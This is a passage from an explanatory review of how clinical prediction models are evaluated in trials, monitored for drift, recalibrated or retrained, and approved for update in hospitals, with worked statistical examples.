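Hiding the predictions removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians in the second group had to confirm, before they could continue, that a hidden prediction was not evidence of whether the patient had the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may still have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. The diseases that the model did show may also have come to mind more easily.

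On these figures, clinicians did better on these decisions when the wrong prediction was hidden than when it was shown, but they did best with no model at all. Whether a hospital should use the model depends on how much its correct predictions help, which the main analysis doesn't measure, and on the relative harm of the two errors. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

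A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. The cases without a model always came first, so fatigue in the later cases may have affected the comparison. The researchers compared each group with the cases without a model but didn't compare the groups with each other, so part of the rise from 50% to 55% could be chance. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by two points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the clinicians who had used such a tool were also older and more often physicians.

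### Designs and the bias each one leaves

To learn whether a model helps, researchers need to know how similar patients fare without it. The main study designs differ in where they get that comparison.

| Design | Comparison | Bias that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise patients | Patients with and without alerts on the same wards | Staff apply what they learn from alerts to everyone, which hides part of the effect |
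| Randomise wards or hospitals | Units with and without the model | A few units can differ by chance, and staff who know their group may select or record patients differently |
| Introduce the model in stages, in random order | Units that have the model and units still waiting for it | Care may improve for other reasons while more units get the model |
| Compare patients around the alert threshold | Patients just above and just below it | Staff may enter data that push a patient over the threshold |
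| Compare before and after | Patients treated before and after the launch | Anything else that changed at the same time |

Randomising patients gives the fairest comparison if staff can treat the two groups differently. In one trial that Kosmidis and colleagues review, a sepsis model prompted phone calls to the charge nurse about patients in only one of two randomly assigned groups. A nurse who has taken several such calls may start to notice the same signs in patients in the other group. The death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower in the group with the model, but the trial had only 142 patients. If the groups were equal in size, the difference was about nine deaths, so a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the result considerably.

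Randomising whole teams avoids much of the spillover between patients. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) randomised 120 primary care teams, so that 181 clinicians received a model's results and 177 did not.

Regression discontinuity compares patients just above and just below a threshold, without randomisation. If alerts fire at a score of 60, patients who score 59 and 61 should be almost equally ill, but only those who score 61 get the alert. The result applies only to the few patients near the threshold. Gallo and colleagues used this design to study an alert from Epic's deterioration index that prompted a meeting between nurse and doctor. They had 9,938 admissions, but their main analysis used 963 patients.

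Before-and-after studies are the easiest kind to run, but they are also the easiest to misread. CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert at a Canadian hospital, looked beneficial when researchers compared general medicine patients before and after its launch. When they also accounted for changes over the same period on wards without the alert, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the alert helped.

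Some studies instead compare patients whose clinicians responded to an alert with patients whose clinicians didn't. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) includes such a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert at five American hospitals. Clinicians who respond may have more time, or patients whose illness is easier to recognise and treat, so the comparison can favour the alert even if the alert has no effect.

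### How many patients a trial needs

A trial also has to be large enough to detect a realistic benefit. If a share p₁ of patients die without the model and p₂ with it, the number of patients needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%. The value 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, the calculation is

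7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0819) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500 patients per group,

or about 27,000 in all. A fall to 9.5% would take about 55,000 per group.

A trial needs even more patients if it randomises teams or wards, because patients of the same team get similar care and each one adds less new information. The trial of 120 primary care teams had 22,641 patients. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, which pooled this trial with two others, counted its patients as equivalent to 12,216 independent patients. The same adjustment would raise the 13,500 patients per group to about 25,000.

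Researchers can run a trial with fewer patients if they run the model silently in the control group. They can then compare only the patients in each group whose scores crossed the alert threshold, so the effect isn't diluted by thousands who would never have had an alert.

### Electrocardiogram alerts

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and models can find patterns in it that doctors don't usually see. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* identified 11 prospective trials of such models.

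*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports the clearest benefit. In this randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients, the model warned physicians about patients with a high predicted risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), or about one fewer death per 143 patients. In a preplanned analysis, the reduction occurred mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

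However, the confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and the researchers don't know exactly how the alerts prevented deaths, although flagged patients received more intensive care. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a reduction so large that chance probably exaggerated it. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* also notes that several of the trial's authors declared a financial interest in the system.

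A 2025 trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, found no effect on deaths. Its model screened for low ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out less of its blood with each beat than it should. Within 30 days, 4.3% of patients in the alert group and 4.5% in the control group died (hazard ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). Doctors ordered an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that confirms the condition, for 17.1% of patients with the alert system and 17.3% without it. An alert that doesn't lead to more scans has little opportunity to save lives. Thirty days may also be too short to see the benefit of treating a chronic condition.

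The pooled analysis of three trials found that models of this kind increased new diagnoses of low ejection fraction by about 36% (confidence interval 12% to 64%). More diagnoses could lead to better treatment, but they don't show that patients live longer. A trial of an ECG alert in 43,234 patients measured an outcome closer to the alert's purpose, the time taken to reopen a blocked artery after a heart attack. The alert cut the median time for emergency patients from 96 minutes to 82.

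### Sepsis alerts

Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have mostly shown faster treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. An American trial with 598 emergency patients combined an alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group.

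Faster antibiotics are a proxy for better patient outcomes, and their timing may make little difference to patients who only possibly have sepsis. A trial that measured only the time to antibiotics could therefore make an alert look successful even if it led clinicians to treat many people who didn't need antibiotics.

A trial in four American children's emergency departments had a less favourable result. The departments introduced a model for predicting septic shock in stages, in random order. Before each department's start date, the model ran without showing staff its predictions, so researchers could compare visits with and without visible predictions. Kosmidis and colleagues report no material effect, but with only 1,331 eligible visits, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

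Taj and colleagues found nine studies of sepsis, ECG and other alerts in live use with adult medical patients. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised. The largest of the three covered 19 hospitals that introduced a deterioration alert at different times. Nurses reviewed the scores remotely before contacting the ward. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower at hospitals using the system than at those still waiting for it. This is encouraging, but the hospitals did not adopt the system in random order, so those that went first may have been improving anyway.

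### Models that change before the trial ends

People often object that trials are too slow for clinical AI. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) say trials are often too costly, time-consuming and rigid for models that hospitals keep updating. The hospital may be using a different version of the model by the time the trial's results are available.

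One reply is that trials can be faster. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes PRECISE, a randomised trial that runs inside the electronic health records of several hospitals. A model uses five vital signs to identify patients with sepsis who may do better on one type of intravenous fluid than on ordinary saline. The system randomises eligible patients, and in the intervention group an alert prompts the clinician to change the order. Large hospital groups can also enrol patients quickly. At its lowest reported threshold, the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham would have flagged about 250 patients a day. If 10% of such patients died, the group could enrol the 27,000 from the earlier calculation in about 108 days, though a small hospital couldn't do this alone.

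Another reply is that much of what a trial tests stays the same when the model is updated. If nurses respond to alerts and the treatment works, a small update won't change that, but a larger change in who gets an alert might.

### A quasi-experiment that allows updates

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues propose a form of regression discontinuity for models and thresholds that change during the study. The ordinary version assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's. Updates break this assumption, because the results of earlier patients change the scores or the threshold for later ones.

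To solve this, they calculate the score each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold, then compare patients with similar sets of scores who received different care. Suppose a clinic refers patients with a predicted risk above 10% to a prevention programme and later raises the threshold to 15%. A patient with a 12% risk would get a referral before the change but not after it, so researchers can compare similar patients with and without a referral.

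In a simulation, the clinic adjusted its threshold every 100 patients to keep referrals at 30%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true figure was 24.7. The method was less accurate when the clinic recalibrated the model instead, estimating 13.2 points when the true effect was 9.0. These effects are far larger than a one-point change in mortality, which would take many more patients to detect.

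A more basic limitation is that the method allows the model to change but assumes that the mix of patients and their response to treatment stay the same. Hospitals often update models because those things have changed. The method also measures whether the referral helps patients near the threshold, not whether the new version of the model is better than the old one.

### Bounds on the effect of an untested model

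In July 2026, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, proposed a way to use an old trial to judge a new model. Researchers run the new model on the old trial's patients and calculate the best and worst average outcomes it could have produced. The method rests on four main assumptions:

- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a patient than a wrong one would.
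- If two models make the same prediction, clinicians trust the more accurate model more. Their trust makes the outcome at least as good when the prediction is right and at least as bad when it is wrong.
- A neutral prediction, such as no alert, has the same result whichever model makes it. Without this assumption the method still works, but the range may be wider.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

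The researchers must also know the correct prediction for every patient, and the model's output must not affect what counts as correct. Diagnosis from an X-ray can meet these conditions. They are harder to meet for sepsis because an alert can affect whether a patient fits the definition of sepsis.

Suppose a control group has 1,000 patients treated without any model, and the new model would have raised 200 alerts, half of them correct.

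| New model's output | Patients | Survivors without the model | Possible survivors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 800 | 784 | 784 |
| Correct alert | 100 | 70 | 70 to 100 |
| False alert | 100 | 95 | 0 to 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 949 | 854 to 979 |

Patients without an alert fare as before. Those with a correct alert do no worse than before, and those with a false alert do no better. Survival with the model could therefore be anywhere from 85.4% to 97.9%. If the only data come from a control group, the range always includes the current survival rate, so it can't show whether the model helps or harms. A trial that included an older model can narrow the range. For example, if the older model was no more accurate and correctly flagged some of the same patients, their survival in that trial sets a higher minimum for survival with the new model.

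Zhang and colleagues tested the method with data on bail decisions, using simulated judges and defendants instead of patients. For a retrained model, the range was 0.12 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method. The narrower range contained the true value in all five experiments, but 12 percentage points is far too wide to detect a one-point fall in mortality.

The assumptions can also fail. A correct prediction of death may lead doctors to stop a treatment that was helping, as in the self-fulfilling prophecies described earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deferring to a radiologist could count as a neutral prediction, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more treatments when the model deferred to them. Data from the old trial can expose some failures. For example, if two tested models disagreed and patients did worse under the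 one that was right, the first assumption is false. Passing such a check doesn't prove that the assumption holds for a new model.

A model therefore still needs a first full trial despite the objection about speed, but not every update needs one. Neither new method can replace that first trial when the expected benefit is a small fall in mortality. After the trial, a hospital could accept a minor update if the new version flags nearly the same patients and staff respond in the same way. If the update changes many of the alerts, or who receives them, the hospital needs a new comparison, which it can get by leaving randomisation switched on in its record system so that each version has its own control group.

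## Detecting drift and adapting the model

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert because COVID-19 had changed what a fever meant. Suppose that before the pandemic, 100 patients with fever arrived each week and 20 of them had bacterial sepsis. Now another 100 arrive each week with fever from COVID-19, and none of them has bacterial sepsis. The risk for a patient with fever falls from 20% to 10%, and a model that relies on fever raises twice as many alerts to find the same 20 patients.

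*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites an unnamed hospital that shut down its sepsis model after the alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic. Drift, which is distribution shift that develops over time, is often slower and harder to notice than that. A hospital then has to find it, work out its cause and choose a remedy. A model moved to a new hospital may need the same remedies before anyone uses it.

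### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The most direct way to detect drift is to wait for outcomes and compare them with the predictions. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) did this for two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

The first model predicts readmission within 30 days. For each month from January 2018 to March 2022, the researchers divided the observed number of readmissions by the predicted number, so a ratio of 1 means the model predicted the correct total. The ratio showed no significant trend for two and a half years and may have declined in the final year. A decline could mean the model had started to overstate risk, or that better care was preventing readmissions. Vanderbilt uses this model to judge the quality of its care, so recalibrating it after every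 decline could hide the improvements in care it is supposed to measure.

The ratio can also stay at 1 while individual predictions get worse. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk of readmission for each of 100 patients and a 30% risk for each of another 100. If 15 patients in the first group and 25 in the second are readmitted, the total matches the 40 predicted, but the model's estimates are too low for the first group and too high for the second.

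The second model predicts suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who had the outcome. In February 2021, that number rose to 136, so the PPV fell from about 5% to 0.7%, because the hospital had begun to run the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the kinds of patients it had covered before, the number was still only 22, so the increase was not a reason to retrain the model.

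Chance causes many smaller changes in the ratio of observed to predicted events. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 30 readmissions a month, the observed number will usually fall between about 19 and 41, so the ratio can vary between about 0.6 and 1.4 without any drift. A small hospital may need many months of data to detect a real change. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could monitor models together through the networks they already use to exchange records.

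Whether drift is detected depends on the performance measure as well as the number of patients. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues built models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, using about 190,000 cases from one and 181,000 from the other. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital, but calibration drifted for sepsis and delirium, though not for kidney injury. Net benefit at the thresholds of interest did not change significantly, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic.

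A hospital that used these models only to trigger alerts would therefore have had little reason to update them, but one that showed clinicians the predicted risks might have had reason to. The study is weaker evidence about early warning, because its sepsis and delirium labels came from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge. These codes don't show when the illness began, so an alert counted as correct even if it came after doctors had acted. Most of the researchers also worked for Dedalus, a healthcare software company.

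### Monitoring before outcomes are known

Outcomes can take weeks to arrive, and for some models they never arrive automatically. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that monitoring an imaging model's performance requires people to keep labelling new images. Hospitals can instead look for changes in the inputs or the model's scores, which are available immediately.

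A change in the mix of patients can lower a model's overall performance even if the model works as well as before for each kind of patient. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of 50% in one ethnic group and 79% in another. If the two groups contributed equal numbers of cases, overall sensitivity would be about 65%. If the first group's share rose to 80%, overall sensitivity would fall to about 56%. The researchers built the model to test monitoring methods, not for clinical use, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that performs unevenly across patient groups.

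Monitoring without outcome data can't detect concept shift if the distribution of inputs stays the same. Suppose that before COVID-19 vaccines existed, a hospital trained a model to predict death from the disease, and the model's inputs don't include vaccination status. Vaccinated patients die less often than earlier patients with the same recorded inputs. If the distribution of inputs doesn't change, the distribution of the model's scores doesn't either, so no test on inputs or scores can reveal that the predicted risks are now too high.

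A monitor can also raise an alarm about a change that does no harm, because with enough patients, a statistical test can detect a difference far too small to affect care. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about a shift in chest X-rays: whether a monitor can detect it, whether it concerns what the model is predicting, and whether it makes the predictions worse. A monitor can detect a shift without outcome data, but determining whether the shift makes predictions worse then requires further evidence or assumptions.

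### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested this kind of monitoring together with model updating. They used ten years of records from more than 143,000 patients on the general medicine wards of seven academic and community hospitals in Toronto.

Their monitor used a black box shift estimator, a method that needs only the model's outputs and not its inner workings. In its basic form, the estimator assumes label shift. The outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with the outcome still look the same to the model, and so do patients without it. If s is the model's sensitivity, f is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, and π is the frequency of the outcome, the share of all patients flagged is

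a = sπ + f(1 − π).

Developers know s and f from earlier tests and can observe a, so they can solve for the new frequency:

π = (a − f) / (s − f).

In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, s was 60%, f was 6%, and the model flagged 7.62% of patients, which gives a sepsis frequency of 3%. If the model started flagging 9.24%, the formula would give 6%. But if the extra alerts came from patients with viral fevers, as in the pandemic example, f would have risen and sepsis might be no more common than before. In that case, the formula would give twice the true frequency. The formula can estimate the size of a label shift, but it can't establish that one occurred.

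To test whether the new data differed from the old by more than chance, the Toronto researchers used maximum mean discrepancy. This test starts with a measure of similarity, k, which is close to 1 for two patients whose model outputs are nearly equal and close to 0 for two whose outputs are far apart. It then compares the average similarity within each set of patients with the average similarity between the sets:

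MMD² = average k within old + average k within new − 2 × average k between old and new.

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, the result would be 0.80 + 0.78 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.18. We can judge whether 0.18 is large by mixing the patients, dividing them at random into two new sets 1,000 times, and repeating the calculation for each division. If only ten of the random divisions give 0.18 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

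The monitor detected shifts between academic and community hospitals, among younger patients, and among patients who arrived from nursing homes or other acute care. It also detected changes over time linked to COVID-19 and to the introduction of high-sensitivity troponin tests. Some of these shifts hurt performance. A model trained at academic hospitals did worse at community hospitals unless the researchers adapted it. Accuracy fell for some groups, such as patients with respiratory or neurological disorders, when clinicians ordered fewer tests for BNP (a marker of heart strain) or D-dimer (a marker of blood clotting).

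Subasri and colleagues then compared ways to adapt the model. Community hospitals benefited most from a model trained on community patients, or from one trained elsewhere and then fine-tuned on community patients. Training on data from all seven hospitals improved overall performance but didn't help every group equally.

To handle changes over time, the researchers updated the model whenever the monitor detected a significant shift. This worked better than leaving the model unchanged, especially during the pandemic. The best schedule was to update it every 120 days using the most recent 60 days of records. Updating more often, or with records from longer periods, risked fitting the model to temporary patterns or making it lose older ones that still applied. Updating on all encounters worked better than updating only on those the model had predicted correctly or only on those it had flagged.

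This system can detect drift without outcomes, but retraining requires them, so the model can't adapt until enough recent outcomes are available. The best schedule may also be specific to these hospitals, which all serve one city. Another hospital could use the same method to choose its own schedule, but it would have to test that schedule on patients whose data it hadn't used to choose it.

### Remedies, from a data repair to withdrawal

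A hospital should generally try the least invasive remedy that fits the cause, because each step down the table changes more of the model and requires more testing.

| Remedy | What the hospital or developer changes | Shift it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a data mapping | How the record system's codes and units reach the model | An apparent covariate shift: recording has changed but patients have not |
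| Reset the threshold | The score that triggers an alert | Label shift, or another change that leaves the ranking of patients intact |
| Recalibrate | The conversion of scores into risks | Label shift, or a concept shift that changes risks but not their order |
| Refit | The weights on the existing inputs | Concept shift, or a covariate shift towards patients the old weights fit badly |
| Fine-tune | Many or all parameters of an existing neural network | Covariate and concept shift, with most of the old patterns still valid |
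| Withdraw | Whether clinicians see the output | Any shift that the other remedies can't correct in time |

Data mappings often break on a known date, for example when a hospital adopts a new version of a coding system or a software update retires a field. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that hospitals keep a team that tracks planned changes and works out in advance which models they will affect. This takes continuing work from people who understand both the models and the record system, but it can prevent an error that monitoring would find only after the model had used bad data. The team can correct the mapping without new outcome data, but should still check the repaired feed.

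**Resetting the threshold** is enough if clinicians see only an alert and the model still gives sicker patients higher scores. It was the remedy when scores from Epic's updated sepsis model differed widely between hospitals. It can't fix a model that no longer ranks patients correctly. In the pandemic example, raising the threshold would reduce alerts for viral fevers but also miss patients with sepsis who had the same scores.

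**Refitting** re-estimates a model's weights from recent records, using the same inputs. For instance, it can correct the weight on fever if fever has become a weaker sign of sepsis. The developer has to choose how far back the records should go. A short period may contain too few outcomes, while a long one mixes current practice with practice the hospital has abandoned. Refitting can't help if the new situation depends on something outside the inputs, such as a COVID-19 test result. Developers then have to add an input, which creates a new model.

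**Fine-tuning** starts with a neural network's existing parameters and continues training on new data. It needs less data than training from scratch because the network keeps much of what it learned elsewhere, which makes it attractive at a new hospital. But the result is harder to check than a refitted formula with 20 visible weights, because a very large number of parameters may have changed.

**Withdrawal** may be temporary, as when a hospital pauses alerts while developers repair the model. The harm from withdrawing a model depends on whether it was helping. The hospital also has to tell staff clearly that the alerts are off. In the experiment with hidden predictions described earlier, some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, and a nurse who doesn't know the alerts are off could make the same mistake.

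A hospital may have fewer of these choices when a vendor owns the model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny report that some licences for commercial models prohibit local recalibration or retraining, and that vendors don't always document how they trained a model. The hospital can then report the problem, wait for the vendor's next release or stop using the model. Some vendors and professional bodies update their models on a schedule. The American College of Surgeons, for example, revises its surgical risk calculator about twice a year and displays a banner telling users that their patients' estimates may change.

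Drift can also affect some groups of patients more than others. If a model deteriorates only for older patients, an update chosen for its average performance may not help them. Davis, Walsh and Matheny say it is unresolved how much performance must differ between groups before a hospital should pause a model.

### Recalibrating when the outcome becomes rarer

Suppose the share of patients with a disease falls from 10% to 3% and nothing else changes. Patients with the disease have the same mix of inputs as before, and so do patients without it. This is a pure label shift, and developers can correct each prediction without retraining the model. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If p is the old prediction, π₀ the old frequency and π₁ the new one, the corrected odds are

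p/(1 − p) × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

For a predicted risk of 30%, the old odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. The odds of the disease among all patients have fallen from 0.111 to 0.031, a ratio of new to old odds of 0.278. The corrected odds are 0.429 × 0.278 = 0.119, which is a probability of 0.119/1.119, or about 11%.

Counting patients gives the same result. Among 100 patients with an old prediction of 30%, 30 had the disease and 70 did not. Patients with the disease are now 0.3 times as common, which leaves 9. Patients without it make up 97% of the total instead of 90%, so the 70 become about 75. The disease now affects 9 of 84, or about 11%.

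| Old prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 10.7% |
| 60% | 29.5% |
| 80% | 52.7% |

The correction would be a mistake if the disease had become rarer for a different reason. Suppose the hospital opens a clinic for young, healthy people, whose low risks bring the overall frequency down from 10% to 3%. This is covariate shift, so a patient with the same inputs as before still has a 30% risk, and lowering the estimate to 11% could deny her treatment she needs. The fall in frequency is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the hospital has to count how many patients with a predicted risk of about 30% develop the disease.

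When the cause is unclear but outcomes are available, developers can estimate the correction from them. A common form, called logistic recalibration, is

log odds of corrected risk = a + b × log odds of old risk.

Changing a raises or lowers all the predicted risks, and changing b moves them closer together or further apart. The label shift formula is a special case in which b is 1 and a is the logarithm of 0.278. If a model predicts 90% for patients whose real risk is 75%, and 10% for patients whose real risk is 25%, its predictions are too extreme. Setting a to 0 and b to 0.5 corrects both predictions.

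This requires estimating only two numbers, so it takes far fewer patients than refitting the whole model. But as long as b is positive, the ranking of patients doesn't change, so the model gets no better at separating ill patients from healthy ones.

### Training a model to withstand change

Developers can update a model only after the change has happened and the hospital has data on it. They can also try to train a model that will withstand changes they haven't seen, an approach called domain generalisation, but they then have to guess what will change.

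Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, address changes in what gets recorded. They use "clinical presence" for the pattern of which tests clinicians order and when. When a hospital makes a test routine, as in the earlier example, the recorded data show both covariate and concept shift, even though the patients and their diseases are the same.

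Their model, DeepJoint, uses blood tests from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. A neural network condenses the sequence of results into a list of numbers. From this summary, three further networks predict when the next tests will take place, which of 21 tests they will include, and how long the patient will survive. Training minimises the combined error

(1 − α) × L_survival + α × (w₁ × L_timing + w₂ × L_tests),

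where each L is the error on one task, w₁ and w₂ balance the two recording tasks, and α sets how much they count compared with survival. A model that predicts only survival can use ordering patterns in whatever way lowers its error. DeepJoint's summary also has to describe the ordering process itself.

The researchers cite a theorem that suggests why this might help. For very small changes in the inputs, the expected change in a model's error shrinks as the model learns more tasks. If the tasks respond in unrelated ways, this expected change is proportional to 1/√M for M tasks, so with three tasks it would be about 58% as large as with one. If all the tasks respond identically, adding tasks gives no protection. Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be as small as the theorem requires.

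The researchers tested DeepJoint on 31,692 patients in the MIMIC database, which comes from one hospital and has scrambled dates, so they couldn't test it at another hospital or in later years. The database does preserve the day of the week. Among patients who went on to do well, those admitted at weekends had fewer kinds of test than similar patients admitted on weekdays. The researchers trained one version of each model on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, then tested both on the same weekend patients so that the higher weekend death rate wouldn't distort the comparison.

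DeepJoint predicted survival better and was more robust to the change from weekday to weekend than models that ignored ordering patterns. This challenges the common advice to discard those patterns so that a model will work elsewhere, although a move between hospitals is a much larger change. An early warning model would still need the audit described earlier, because ordering patterns can reflect what doctors already suspect.

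Other methods of this kind have a weak record in medicine. Jeanselme and colleagues cite one study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death at hospitals outside the training data. In another, methods for generalising or adapting models didn't improve performance across years in MIMIC. When a third study replaced raw data with features chosen for their clinical meaning, logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, was among the best in accuracy and in how well it carried over to new years.

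These studies mostly concern deaths in intensive care, so their findings may not apply to models that use images or clinical notes. For a model based on vital signs and blood tests, they support starting with a small set of clinically sensible inputs, recalibrating locally, and adopting a more complex method only if it does better on later patients from the same hospital. The Toronto results also support using local data, since community hospitals did best with models trained or fine-tuned on community patients.

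### Retraining on care that the model has changed

Updating a model on new records assumes that those records show what would happen to future patients. Once clinicians act on the model's predictions, the records also reflect the effects of those actions.

Suppose 100 similar patients each have a 40% risk of dying without early treatment. The model correctly predicts 40%, which is above the hospital's threshold of 20%, and raises an alert for each of them. Doctors treat them early, and only 15 die. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes will show that the model overstates the risk. If developers retrain it on these records, it will predict 15%, which is below the threshold. The next 100 such patients get no alert, and if doctors have come to depend on the alerts, 40 of them die. Retraining on those records raises the prediction to 40% again, and the alerts resume.

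Automatically updating the model whenever calibration drifts would therefore start this cycle because the model had worked. As described earlier, van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if acting on it has changed nobody's risk.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* describes a 2023 simulation of this problem, based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. The simulated models predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission.

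| Simulated sequence | Effect |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney injury model, then trains a new mortality model | The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| The hospital introduces both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second result means that this problem can affect a model before anyone uses it. Doctors who respond to kidney alerts also change which patients die, so a hospital that runs a dozen models may have few records unaffected by them.

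These figures come from a simulation and depend on how often clinicians act on predictions and how well the treatment works. A model distorts new training data more when it improves outcomes more, and in real trials alerts have often had small effects. The electrocardiogram alert with the clearest benefit reduced deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%, which would distort the data much less than a fall from 40% to 15%.

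*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical case that retraining can't correct. A rule excludes some patients from ECMO, and because those patients never receive it, each round of retraining confirms the rule.

The researchers who ran the simulation recommend that developers simulate their update plan for each hospital before using a model there. They also recommend recording how and when predictions affect decisions, because most proposed remedies depend on this information. With it, developers can try to estimate patients' risk without treatment, using the methods described earlier for treatment that starts after the prediction. Those methods need some similar untreated patients, and a very effective alert leaves few of them.

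A hospital could create such a group by withholding alerts from some patients at random. In the example above, withholding them from 10 of every 100 patients would cause 2.5 extra deaths on average. That might be acceptable during a trial, when nobody knows whether the alerts work, but it is hard to defend once the trial has shown that they do. The hospital may then do better to keep the original model and its older training records, and update only the parts that treatment hasn't affected.

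### Why an update keeps the wrong label

Recalibrating, refitting and fine-tuning all bring predictions closer to the recorded label. The best they can do is predict E[y | x], the average label among patients with inputs x. If patients' real need is y*, the remaining gap is

E[y* | x] − E[y | x].

Newer records and better training don't reduce this gap, because the records don't contain y*.

In the earlier example, 10% of people in each of two groups are ill, but clinicians diagnose 8% of one group and 4% of the other. A developer who recalibrates the model separately for each group, perhaps for fairness, will get average predicted risks of 8% and 4%. If the second group then makes fewer visits during a pandemic and clinicians diagnose only 3% of it, the monitor will detect drift, and the update will lower that group's average predicted risk to 3%. Just as many people in the group are ill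 as before, but the model now gives them even lower priority.

The care-management algorithm would have passed this kind of monitoring, since it predicted costs accurately. Fixing a wrong label means choosing another, training a new model on it and repeating the tests. Until that is done, withdrawing the model is the only remedy in the table that is sure to stop the label from influencing care.

### Deciding whether a new version is safe to use

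An update can introduce new errors, so someone has to decide whether each new version is fit for use. Lee and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to update a model. It may learn continuously, adjusting its parameters almost in real time, or developers may retrain or recalibrate it and release occasional updates. Continuous learning responds faster but leaves little time to check each change. Most medical AI products are locked after approval and don't learn from new data, according to Farhad Abtahi of Sweden's Karolinska Institute, so every improvement requires retraining and validation.

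Abtahi and colleagues developed a framework for these decisions called AEGIS, which they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that AEGIS applies rules fixed in advance to each new version. There are four possible results:

- approve the new version
- approve it with conditions
- refer it for clinical review
- reject it.

The alarm that signals when the current model needs checking has to be separate from the decision to accept an update, because rejecting an update doesn't make the current model safe. If a retrained sepsis model misses too many cases, the hospital can keep the current one as long as it still works. But if the alarm has also gone off for the current model, the hospital may have to withdraw it until developers produce a version that passes.

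The researchers tested AEGIS on a model that detects sepsis in past intensive-care records and on one that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans. Together, the tests produced all four results. This shows that the procedure can handle two very different kinds of model, but not that it makes patients safer, which would depend on the limits people write into the rules. AEGIS only supports decisions, and manufacturers and regulators remain responsible for them.

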